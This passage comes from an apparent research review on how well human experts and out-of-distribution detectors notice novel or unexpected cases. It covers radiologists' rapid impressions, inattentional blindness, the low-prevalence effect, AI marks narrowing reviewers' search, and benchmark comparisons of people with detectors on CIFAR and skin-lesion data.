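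In later experiments, the radiologists could do the task even with images of a cancer patient's other, healthy breast, so their success did not depend on happening to look straight at a tumour. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms that clinics had reported as normal, from women whose cancer doctors found only at a later screening. According to Wu and Wolfe, the radiologists still did better than chance on the mammograms with no visible lesion, probably because the texture of the tissue was already unusual.

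Researchers in this field measure accuracy with *d*′, the distance between the average response to abnormal images and the average response to normal ones, in standard deviations. A *d*′ of 0 corresponds to guessing. If both sets of responses follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) summarises the earlier experiments that produced the *d*′ values below.

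| What radiologists saw | *d*′ | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 0.2 seconds | 1.0 | 76% |
| Chest X-rays, no time limit | 2.5 | 96% |
| Mammograms, 0.5 seconds | 1.14 | 79% |
| Mammograms, no time limit | 1.9 | 91% |
| The healthy breast of a cancer patient, brief view | about 0.6 | 66% |
| Patches of breast tissue without the lesion, brief view | about 0.4 | 61% |

Raat and colleagues report a *d*′ of about 1 for quarter-second views. *Finding cancer in mammograms* reports about 0.7 for the same viewing time and about 1 for two seconds. The signal is weak in both studies. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a radiologist with a *d*′ of 1 would catch only 26% of the abnormal images, compared with 60% at a *d*′ of 1.9.

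Raat and colleagues also tested whether looking longer strengthens the impression. Sixteen radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second, and another 11 could look for as long as they liked but had to rate their first impression without searching for a lesion. The second group took about five and a half seconds per image and did somewhat better by *d*′ but not by AUROC, so there was no clear gain. Most of the improvement under normal reading conditions therefore seems to come from searching the image, not from a longer first impression. Twenty-three people without medical training did no better than guessing in either condition.

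Radiologists' first impressions of mammograms are not very consistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice, seeing each for half a second. On a scale of agreement with their own earlier ratings, only 13 reached 0.6, the usual minimum for a reliable measure, and none reached 0.75, which counts as good. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. The radiologists with the most accurate impressions were also the most consistent, so a clinic could in principle identify them.

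The radiologists in Raat and colleagues' experiment each read at least 2,000 mammograms a year, looking for cancer, so their impression shows rapid recognition of an abnormality they have had a lot of practice finding. This is another reason for caution in applying these results to novel inputs. The experiments did not test whether a disease the radiologists had never met would produce the same feeling that something is wrong. Software may also be able to detect the signal, since *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* shows that a program can predict the impression from measurements of the whole image.

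### Violated expectations

Experts also notice a problem when events stop fitting their explanation of them. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004), in *Problem detection*, studied how this happens by reviewing more than 1,000 incidents that nurses, firefighters, naval officers, weather forecasters and others had described in interviews about difficult decisions. They added five interviews with wildland firefighters and three with surgeons. They did not count how often anything occurred, and they treat the accounts as a source of hypotheses because memory can distort them.

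In one incident, an experienced nurse supervising a trainee in a neonatal intensive care unit walked past a baby and saw that its skin was mottled and its colour was off. She then noticed that its belly was slightly rounded, that a small puncture in its heel was still bleeding, and that its temperature had dropped across four readings. She concluded that the baby was ill and immediately called a doctor. The baby turned out to have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The trainee had also seen the temperature fall, but she thought the baby was cold and turned up the heat in the incubator.

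Klein and colleagues argue that people often detect a subtle problem by doubting their current explanation, which the paper calls a "frame", and replacing it. An earlier theory held that people add up discrepancies until the total passes a threshold, which is roughly how a detector works. Klein and colleagues object that this theory takes for granted the hardest part, recognizing a discrepancy. A falling temperature counts as one only for someone who already has another explanation in mind, such as infection. They concede that in some incidents several anomalies together did alert people to a problem, although the anomalies mattered because they fitted a pattern.

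People sometimes notice that a case is unusual because something they expected did not happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US naval commander received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet missile roughly toward his ship. He prepared his crew, but then noticed that no other ship in the area was reporting a missile, although all of them should have detected it. He correctly concluded that the report was probably wrong. A detector that examined only the report would have had no basis for flagging it.

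Expertise can also lead people to hold on to a false explanation. Klein and colleagues describe control-room operators in power plants and steel mills who kept an assessment that had been reasonable at first and explained away the evidence against it. New staff who arrived later often found the fault because they were not committed to the earlier explanation. Klein and colleagues propose two hypotheses for research. The first is that each anomaly a person explains away makes the next one easier to dismiss, until the explanation suddenly collapses. The second is that people who receive a computer's appraisal of a situation will be slower to detect early signs of trouble than people who build up their own picture. If the second is correct, a dermatologist who reads "basal cell carcinoma" before looking at the photograph may be less likely to think of eczema.

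Interviews like these cannot give a false-alarm rate, because people remember and recount the hunches that turned out to matter, and they do so knowing the outcome. In another incident, a nurse distrusted repeated tests that put a baby's blood sugar within the acceptable range, because the baby was pale, sweating and shaking. A laboratory test proved her right. If it had proved her wrong, she would seem as stubborn as the control-room operators, and she might never have mentioned the incident to an interviewer.

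#### Surgeons who slow down

*Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton and Regehr, 2010) is based on interviews with 28 surgeons and 147 hours spent observing five of them or their colleagues during 29 operations. Much of an experienced surgeon's work is automatic, and the study describes how surgeons switch to more effortful attention. Their responses ranged from stopping the operation altogether to making small adjustments while continuing to work. The researchers use the term "drifting" for a surgeon's failure to switch when needed, which led to errors or near misses.

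Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) gives more detail on what surgeons did. Those who stopped because they were uncertain might check the patient's scans or ask a colleague, while others told people in the room to be quiet or dropped out of a conversation. Slowing down is not always a response to novelty, because it could be prompted by a complication or a critical stage that the surgeon had planned for, as well as by unusual anatomy. The researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for good judgement and had no comparison group, so the study can't establish that surgeons have fewer accidents if they slow down more often.

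Experts may not agree on which moments are unusual. St-Martin showed the same videos of gallbladder operations to ten surgeons, who had each performed more than 250 such operations, and asked them to think aloud. The surgeons agreed closely about some worrying moments but differed considerably overall. St-Martin had hoped to use the shared moments for teaching and assessment, but instead raised the possibility that surgical judgement has no "gold standard". A hospital's chance of catching an odd case could therefore depend a good deal on who is on duty.

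### Knowledge from outside the image

The interviews clearly show what kinds of information people use, and much of it is unavailable to a detector that receives only a model's inputs. The naval commander knew that other ships were nearby and what they would normally report. A dermatologist may know that a patient has just started using a new soap, or that the clinic's camera broke last week. A photograph of the patient's skin doesn't contain these facts, so a score computed from it can't reflect them.

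People also have causal knowledge. The nurse who distrusted the blood-sugar tests knew how the test strips worked and considered whether she had left the blood on for too short a time, or washed it off with hot water instead of cold. She could weigh two explanations, a healthy baby or a faulty test. A detector can flag an unusual reading, but judging whether the reading is correct would require a separate model of how the measuring device fails. Causal knowledge also helps people separate harmless oddities from dangerous ones. Ink beside a mole looks strange, but a doctor knows that it does not change the disease.

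Finally, a person can often say what is odd and find out more. The neonatal nurse told the doctor about the baby's temperature, colour, lethargy and bleeding, and he ordered cultures to test for infection. A high novelty score would have given him reason to worry without indicating what to test for. The half-second impression resembles a detector's score in this respect, because radiologists can't point to what caused it, and it is useful mostly as a reason to look longer.

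These advantages depend on how an organisation sets up the reviewer's job. A reviewer who sees only the photograph and the model's answer, with ten seconds for each case and no way to contact the patient, has little more information than the detector. Engineers could also reduce the reviewer's advantage by giving the detector the patient's record or data about the camera. CheXstray, for example, uses the technical data stored with each X-ray.

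### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein spent much of his documenting its successes. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out when each of them was right. They reviewed existing research and did not run a new experiment. Both accept a definition by the psychologist Herbert Simon, under which intuition is simply recognition: a cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Recognition of this kind can be accurate only under two conditions:

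- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues. A building about to collapse in a fire very likely gives early signs, whereas public information about a company can't reliably predict its share price, because the price already reflects it.
- The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

People can learn regular patterns even when outcomes depend partly on chance. Poker players, for example, can develop real skill even though they often lose with good hands. But misleading feedback can teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein cite an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself.

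Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions for reliable intuition hold. People tend to feel sure when the information in front of them is consistent, even if it is flimsy, and they can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it is right. A reviewer's confidence therefore shares some of the weakness of a classifier's. Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by the environment and by the person's history of learning in it.

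Kahneman and Klein also argue that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors may judge figures such as unpaid invoices well but do much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The two agree on this subject but emphasise different examples. Klein emphasises professionals such as engineers and forecasters, who get clear feedback and tend to refuse questions outside their competence, while Kahneman emphasises those who go beyond what they know without noticing.

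Kahneman and Klein give reasons for both optimism and doubt about whether experts will notice that a case is unusual. They regard the ability to recognise an anomaly as one sign of genuine expertise, and note that some physicians can tell when a case fits no familiar category and needs a deliberate search for the diagnosis. But they also mention expert firefighters who faced a skyscraper fire in which the structure's heat shielding had unexpected damage. The firefighters had had no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves.

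### Scarce feedback on unusual cases

Physicians learn what typical cases look like by seeing thousands of them in ordinary work, and they use that knowledge to notice when a case is unusual. But judging what an unusual case means, or whether it matters, requires experience of similar cases, which are rare by definition. An expert's feeling that a case is unusual therefore deserves more trust than the expert's view of what it is.

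Suppose a reviewer reads 5,000 cases a year, about as many as the radiologists in Raat and colleagues' study, and one in 1,000 is novel. The reviewer will see five novel cases a year. If these are spread evenly over 20 rare conditions, each condition will appear about once every four years. That is too rarely for the reviewer to learn its signs from experience, even if someone always reports the outcome.

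The feedback that reviewers do get may also be one-sided. Suppose a reviewer flags three of the five novel cases and 1% of the ordinary ones, which is about 50 false alarms. Colleagues investigate the 53 flagged cases and report that 50 of them, or 94%, were ordinary. Nobody investigates the two novel cases that the reviewer passed, at least until a patient comes back, so the reviewer doesn't hear about the misses. This feedback encourages the reviewer to flag fewer cases, which would lower the hit rate further.

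Reviewers of a model's work also need feedback on the model's errors, because they can have years of experience with eczema and still not know that a particular classifier has no category for it. If the model takes over all the routine cases, reviewers may see too few of them to maintain a sense of what is ordinary.

Software does not automatically have an advantage over people when examples are scarce. Kahneman and Klein write that building a good algorithm requires, among other things, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Novel inputs meet neither requirement, and detector designers have as few examples of them as human reviewers do.

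Organisations can partly make up for the shortage by pooling experience. The neonatal nurses could not at first explain how they recognised infected babies, but they described a range of cues when interviewers asked about specific incidents. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme, so that new nurses could learn signs that they would otherwise have taken years to encounter.

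## When people miss what they did not expect

A reviewer can know the signs of an unusual case and still not see them. People concentrating on one task often fail to notice something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The best-known demonstration is the basketball experiment that gave the Invisible Gorilla Effect its name, in which about half of the viewers missed the gorilla. People also miss things they are looking for if those things seldom appear. This low-prevalence effect is a particular problem for a reviewer whose main job is to catch exceptions.

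### Gorillas, tumours and misplaced sentences

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A CT scan is a stack of images that the radiologist scrolls through. The last stack had 239 images, and on five of them the researchers placed a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training also missed it.

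Radiologists don't look for gorillas in scans, so the gorilla result might not apply to real diseases. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested this with a scan from an actual patient. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 cm across. The tumour was visible on 17 of that scan's 66 images. When asked directly afterwards whether the scan showed signs of breast cancer, 33 of the 50 radiologists (66%) said no, and 15 (30%) said no when asked about the lymph nodes.

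Another 30 radiologists viewed the same scan with a checklist of possible findings that included both abnormalities. Three missed the lymph nodes and only one missed the tumour, so the tumour was easy to see for radiologists who had a reason to look for it. This group worked online and saw two scans instead of seven, but those differences are unlikely to explain why the share who missed the tumour fell from 66% to 3%.

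Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers and found that many do not clearly isolate the effect. The object in a strict test must be entirely unexpected, so each person can be shown only one. Williams and colleagues' scan had two, and noticing one could have led a radiologist to look for the other. The tumour also lay outside the chest wall, where radiologists searching for lung nodules have little reason to look. On the other hand, three of the 17 radiologists who reported the tumour had said no to at least one earlier, more general question about whether the scan was unusual. Some of them may have been agreeing with a leading question. If so, the true miss rate was above 66%.

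Telling people what to look for makes a large difference. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients, while two colleagues who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. This only works if someone can name the finding in advance, which nobody can do for a truly novel input. A general instruction seems to help less. In another study, radiologists told to report anything of concern in abdominal scans found 44% of the abnormalities on average, and did no better in the organ the researchers had drawn their attention to.

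People also miss unexpected content when they read. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, one of which contained an out-of-place sentence. In one version the sentence was a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 of 44 physicians (75%) pointed it out. In the other version it described a normal examination of the patient's pupils, in the middle of findings about the patient's bones, and only 10 of 46 (22%) pointed it out. Some physicians may have noticed the sentence about the pupils and not thought it worth mentioning, since the finding was normal and the researchers never asked about it directly. Although 43 physicians pointed out the out-of-place sentence, only one participant wrote that they would contact the radiology department.

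### Attention set for the target

The usual explanation is that people prepare for a search by favouring the features of the target and suppressing those of everything else. Hults and colleagues cite experiments in which people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones were more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey shape than a light grey one. The pattern reversed when people tracked the white shapes. A radiologist searching for something pale may therefore be more likely to notice a pale anomaly than a dark one. Anthony and colleagues found a similar bias in detectors, which more easily caught marks coloured like the lesions their classifiers relied on.

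Resemblance to the target doesn't help people notice an unexpected item if it also resembles everything around it. The sentence about pupils sounded like the rest of a medical report, so the physicians had to think about its meaning to see that it was out of place. In this respect it was like a near-OOD input, while the television quotation was like a far-OOD one. But even a far-OOD item, such as the gorilla, can go unseen if the viewer is searching for small, pale spots.

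More viewing time may do little to help people notice unexpected objects. In *Now or never*, Wood and Simons (2019) ran three experiments with about 1,500 people and found that those who noticed an unexpected object did so soon after it appeared. Doubling or tripling the time it stayed visible barely changed the share who noticed it. The result may not fully transfer to radiology, because the displays moved and a radiologist can return to an image. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who has dismissed part of an image is unlikely to notice an oddity there just by continuing the same search.

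People can also look directly at a target they expect and still miss it. Wu and Wolfe describe an eye-tracking study of lung nodules that clinicians had missed. The clinicians had never looked at about 30% of the nodules, had glanced at 25%, and had looked at the remaining 45% long enough to suggest that they considered them and wrongly dismissed them. People also have a poor memory of where they have looked. When viewers of everyday scenes tried to mark the places they had just fixated, they did no better than when guessing where another person would have looked. A reviewer's belief that they checked the whole image is therefore weak evidence that they did.

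### Experience and noticing

Experts might have more attention to spare for surprises if practice makes the main task easier. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, pooled 14 samples with 1,153 people, including nurses, police officers, drivers and basketball players. On average, 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected item. Experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times those of novices, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are consistent with a moderate advantage, no difference or a slight disadvantage for experts.

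That average combines results that point in opposite directions. All but the last two rows of the table come from the samples in Ekelund and colleagues' analysis. The last two come from Robson and Tangen's *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023).

| Task | Unexpected item | Experts who noticed | Less experienced people who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic stop | Gun on the dashboard | 50 of 75 | 42 of 100 |
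| Video of a resuscitation | Disconnected oxygen supply | 13 of 43 | 11 of 56 |
| Video of an operation | Patient moving, leaking catheter (average) | 10 of 31 | 28 of 46 |
| Matching fingerprints | Small gorilla at the edge | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Matching fingerprints | Large gorilla across the print | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Across all the samples, Ekelund and colleagues found that the surprise's relevance to the expert's field made no notable difference. The gun might suggest that experts do better when the surprise matters in their profession, but medical students noticed a moving patient more often than anaesthetists did, even though it matters to an anaesthetist's work.

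Robson and Tangen offer an explanation for why experts sometimes do worse than novices. They drew the large gorilla as a pattern of thickened ridges, like those produced when someone presses harder with a finger. Fingerprint analysts learn to disregard such changes because two prints from the same finger can differ in this way. The analysts spent about twice as long as the novices on the print with the gorilla, and matched prints correctly 93% of the time, compared with 69% for the novices. They probably missed the gorilla because they had learned so well to ignore thickened ridges. Mahalanobis distance similarly discounts common variation. The experiment was small, though, and the difference between analysts and novices is not statistically significant if one counts only the people who mentioned the gorilla without a prompt.

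Among the radiologists Williams and colleagues studied, neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans read each week predicted who saw the tumour, and chest specialists did no better than others. Hults and colleagues add that tests of memory and attention do not reliably predict who will notice unexpected objects. If so, a hospital can't solve the problem by choosing better reviewers. Hults and colleagues suggest a second look by someone with different expectations or a different task, for whom the odd finding might be relevant.

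### Why people miss rare targets

In experiments on the low-prevalence effect, people know exactly what they are looking for but miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% and misses rose from 7% to 30%. Later studies found the effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers.

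Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the leading account of this effect, which has two thresholds. The identification threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling something a target. The quitting threshold determines how long the person searches before answering that no target is present. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. Their ability to tell targets from other things, *d*′, stays about the same, and false alarms usually fall as misses rise.

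Raising the identification threshold is a sensible response to rarity if all errors are equally bad. Suppose the evidence from ordinary images follows a bell curve centred on 0, and the evidence from targets follows one centred on *d*′, both with a standard deviation of 1. An observer who wants to be right as often as possible should answer "target" above the threshold

*t* = *d*′/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d*′

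where *p* is the share of images that contain a target. With a *d*′ of 3 and targets in half the images, the best threshold is 1.5, and the observer misses 6.7% of targets. If only 1% of images contain a target, the best threshold rises to 3.03. The observer now misses 51% of targets but raises a false alarm on only 0.12% of ordinary images. The people in Wolfe's experiment moved in the same direction. In medicine or security a miss usually costs far more than a false alarm, so this way of maximising correct answers is the wrong goal. If a miss were 99 times as costly, the best threshold at 1% prevalence would return to 1.5.

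People can miss rare targets even when they don't stop searching early. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people who monitored a continuously changing display, so they never had to decide when to stop searching and answer "no target". They attribute the misses to a higher threshold for responding to an item. A reviewer who watches a steady stream of cases may therefore miss rare ones without cutting any search short. In other tasks, part of the effect is habit. After pressing "absent" many times in a row, people press it again before they have finished looking.

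Feedback also affects how people respond to rare targets. Caruso and colleagues review experiments on road hazards and on identifying abnormal blood cells in which rarity made people more cautious about reporting targets only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even became more willing to assign borderline items to the rare category. When targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Hearing mainly about false alarms is even more discouraging for a reviewer.

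#### Very rare targets

Laboratory studies rarely show a target in fewer than 1% of trials, because participants would have to complete thousands of trials to see it a few times. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in simulated X-rays of luggage. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives the hit rates from about 200 million trials. Players found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases. Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those in only 27% of cases.

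The relationship was close to logarithmic (adjusted R² of 0.92), so each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered its detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Detection depended on how often the individual item appeared. Mitroff points out that although about 1% of mammograms show cancer, any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Novel inputs are probably rarer still. In the earlier example, where 20 rare conditions together make up one case in 1,000, each appears in 0.005% of cases, a thirtieth of the cut-off for the game's rarest items.

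Most Airport Scanner players were not professionals, and they had less practice at recognising the rare items, so the drop may reflect unfamiliarity as well as low expectations. They also had a list of what to find, which a reviewer of novel inputs does not. But a reviewer may notice that a case doesn't fit without looking for a particular target, and the game did not test that. The 27% figure is a reason for concern about rare items that people have to recognise individually, but it is not an estimate of how often reviewers catch novelty in general.

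### Inserted test cases and other countermeasures

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer, showing them the display in two halves, and using an eye tracker to point out areas they have not yet looked at. Studies disagree about whether having two people search each image reduces the effect. Telling participants to pick the item that most resembled the target, even if they thought there was no target, eliminated the effect. But this instruction produces a selection on every image, and the effect returned when researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the selected item was a target.

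Inserting known targets works better. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. For half of the students, all 50 added trials contained a T and were scattered through the block. For the other students, 25 of the added trials contained a T, and all 50 ran together in the middle of the block. Both versions significantly raised the hit rate on the original trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. The students also searched about 8% longer before answering that there was no T (2.99 seconds against 2.76).

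Later experiments showed that the benefit is narrow. Students who searched for both a T and an O improved mainly on whichever letter the inserted trials had shown more often. Eye tracking indicated that the inserted trials drew their gaze towards items that shared features with that letter, but didn't make them inspect more items overall. The feedback seemed to matter less than the students' impression that targets had become more common.

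This is a serious limitation for novel inputs. If an organisation inserts images of eczema and scars into a dermatologist's queue, the dermatologist will probably get better at spotting eczema and scars, but these experiments give no evidence of improvement on a condition that nobody thought to insert. An earlier baggage experiment is somewhat more encouraging, because inserted guns and knives helped people find other guns and knives, though these belonged to the same two categories.

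This approach could also require too many inserted cases. The scattered trials raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. The reviewer in the same example, with five novel cases among 5,000 a year, would need 1,660 extra cases to reach 25%. Inserting fewer might work, and airports already do this. Threat Image Projection adds fictitious weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found one, though its main purposes are training and monitoring. For mammograms, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

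Another approach is to change people's feedback or motivation. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people so willing to answer "cancer" that the usual pattern reversed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports benefits from both false feedback and motivation. However, deceiving professionals about their error rate would be hard to justify or keep up, and a lower identification threshold leads to more false alarms.

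### AI marks and the reviewer's eye

A program that marks suspicious spots gives the reviewer a narrow search task, much like the instruction to find lung nodules. If the program marks the novel input, as when a classifier labels eczema as basal cell carcinoma, the reviewer will look at the rash but may accept the wrong label. If it instead marks a nodule on a scan that shows an unfamiliar disease elsewhere, the reviewer may never look at the disease.

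Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) studied the second danger in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* They asked 47 untrained people to find targets in visual noise, some with help from a simulated program that marked 75% of targets and 10% of distractors. In the first experiment, the marks improved overall performance, but people missed unmarked targets more often than people without the program missed equivalent targets. In the second, the marks helped people identify items instead of locating them, and the researchers found no significant increase in missed unmarked targets. In both experiments, people with the program looked at less of the image.

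Experienced radiologists seem to shift their gaze in a similar way. Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists. With AI support, their AUROC for breast cancer rose from 93% to 97%. They looked directly at a smaller part of the breast and spent longer on the areas with lesions. This is a better use of time for cancers the program can find, but it means radiologists look at less of the image when there is something the program can't find. Experts normally skip areas where targets are unlikely, so the reduced coverage alone doesn't prove that they would miss more. The study did not include other kinds of unexpected findings.

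Experiments on surgical displays have tested whether people notice things they did not expect, although the displays did not use AI. Hults and colleagues review studies of augmented reality, which superimposes anatomical outlines on the surgeon's view. In one study, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head that contained a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. Twelve of 17 people with an ordinary display noticed at least one of these, compared with one of 15 who had the outlines, even though the outlines made their steering more accurate. In another study, nine of ten people without guidance noticed a surgical clip, compared with ten of 30 with superimposed outlines and four of ten with guidance on a separate screen. Guidance on the separate screen did not cover the clip, so attending to the guidance probably caused some of the misses.

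A fourth study found an effect of workload but not of the overlay. Of the people who had to count the movements of surgical instruments, 8% noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those who only watched. The participants watched a video and did not have to operate any equipment. If workload is the main cause, an AI that makes the routine task easier could leave a reviewer more attention for surprises, while one that adds boxes, scores and alerts to check could leave less.

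Some of these errors predate AI. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, reports a classification of 1,269 errors from case conferences at a US Army medical centre. In 22%, the radiologist stopped looking after finding one abnormality, and in 6%, they relied uncritically on an earlier report. An AI's mark could plausibly have the same effect as a first abnormality, and its written answer the same effect as an earlier report. Case conferences don't sample errors at random, so these percentages don't show how often such lapses happen in ordinary work.

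### Unaided detection after regular use of AI

Regular use of AI might also weaken a person's ability to find things without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes polyps. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI program for highlighting polyps. They compared 795 examinations done before the program was introduced with 648 done afterwards without using it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

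The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so lack of training does not explain the decline. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed when the program arrived, such as the workload or which patients were examined without AI. The decline remained after adjusting for measured differences between patients, but unmeasured differences could still explain it. The study period was also short, and the decline could reflect a habit of waiting for the program's signal more than a lasting loss of skill.

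Endoscopists routinely look for polyps and know what an adenoma looks like, so these growths are not novel to them. In this study, they found an adenoma in about a quarter of patients. If doctors find fewer adenomas because they inspect less of the bowel, they could miss unfamiliar growths too. If they inspect just as much but have become slower to recognise adenomas, their ability to notice something strange might be unchanged. Which of these has happened cannot be determined from the adenoma detection rate alone.

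## People and detectors tested on the same kinds of novelty

Researchers usually test detectors and people separately. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that human accuracy is often known for classifying images but not for near-OOD detection. A few studies allow a comparison, on novelty that ranges from diseases the detector wasn't trained on to inverted gravity in a video game. Only some of these studies asked people to pick out what didn't belong. The others asked people to name or diagnose what they saw, and a doctor who correctly diagnoses a blurred photograph might not have flagged it as unusual.

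### New categories of object

Fort and colleagues produced a human benchmark by taking the test themselves. Their program displayed 20 small photographs at a time, drawn with equal probability from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The task was to click on every photograph that belonged to one of CIFAR-10's ten categories, such as cat, ship or truck. Over three sessions and 3,780 photographs, the average AUROC was 95.9%. The table compares this with software that also treated CIFAR-10 as familiar.

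| Observer | What it had to go on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Names of the ten categories | 95.9% |
| CLIP | Names of the ten categories | 89.2% |
| CLIP | Names of the familiar and the novel categories | 94.7% |
| Pre-trained convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 training images | 95.5% |
| Pre-trained vision transformer, softmax | CIFAR-10 training images | 97.8% |
| Pre-trained vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 training images | 98.5% |
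| Pre-trained vision transformer, extra trained layer | The same, plus one example of each novel category | 99.0% |

The best transformers seem to outperform the person by about three points, but the figures are not directly comparable. The person's clicks give only one hit rate *H* and one false-alarm rate *F*, so the ROC curve is two straight lines and the area under it is (1 + *H* − *F*)/2. An area of 95.9% could therefore come from a hit rate of 95.9% and a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. A detector's ROC curve has many points and normally has more area under it.

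The bell-curve assumption used earlier for AUROC allows a rough correction. If the person's impressions of familiar and novel photographs followed two bell curves of equal width, error rates of 4.1% on each would correspond to a full AUROC of about 99.3%. A detector with an AUROC of 98.5% would get about 93.8% of yes-or-no answers right at its best single threshold. On this assumption, the person did better than the transformer. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so it is safest to conclude only that the two were close.

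The person may also have been unusually good at the task. Fort and colleagues knew the image collections well, whereas five participants in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) named only 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. But some of Fort and colleagues' errors may have been reasonable answers. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, which count as novel even when trucks are one of the familiar categories.

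Neither the people nor the transformers faced a truly unknown kind of object. The transformers had trained on ImageNet-21K, which covers thousands of categories, and Fort and colleagues liken this to a person's general familiarity with the world. Both could recognise a sunflower and conclude that it was not on the list. Software without such broad training does much worse. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues tested had an AUROC of about 85% on the same novel photographs.

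A longer list of familiar categories favours software over people. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, the best transformer still reached 96.2%. Fort and colleagues did not take this test themselves, because a person would have had to keep 100 categories in mind. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that annotators working with ImageNet's 1,000 categories often overlooked familiar objects. Someone reviewing a classifier with many categories would probably need to look the categories up.

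Comparing detectors with people would make little sense for some inputs. Fort and colleagues trained a network on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Its AUROC was 77%, which is poor, but a person reading 250 letters of DNA without software could presumably only guess.

### Diseases missing from the training data

The 2019 skin-lesion competition provides the best comparison on a professional task. Combalia and colleagues recruited 18 dermatologists with at least two years of regular experience reading magnified skin images. After practising on 90 training images, the dermatologists sorted batches of 30 test images into the eight trained diseases and a ninth category, "not trained". They gave 2,460 answers on 1,269 images. The table shows the percentage that people and programs classified correctly.

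| Correct diagnosis | Dermatologists | All programs | Top three programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 56 | 76 | 76 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70 | 80 | 91 |
| Melanoma | 62 | 58 | 70 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65 | 31 | 62 |
| Condition not in the training data | 26 | 6 | 1 |

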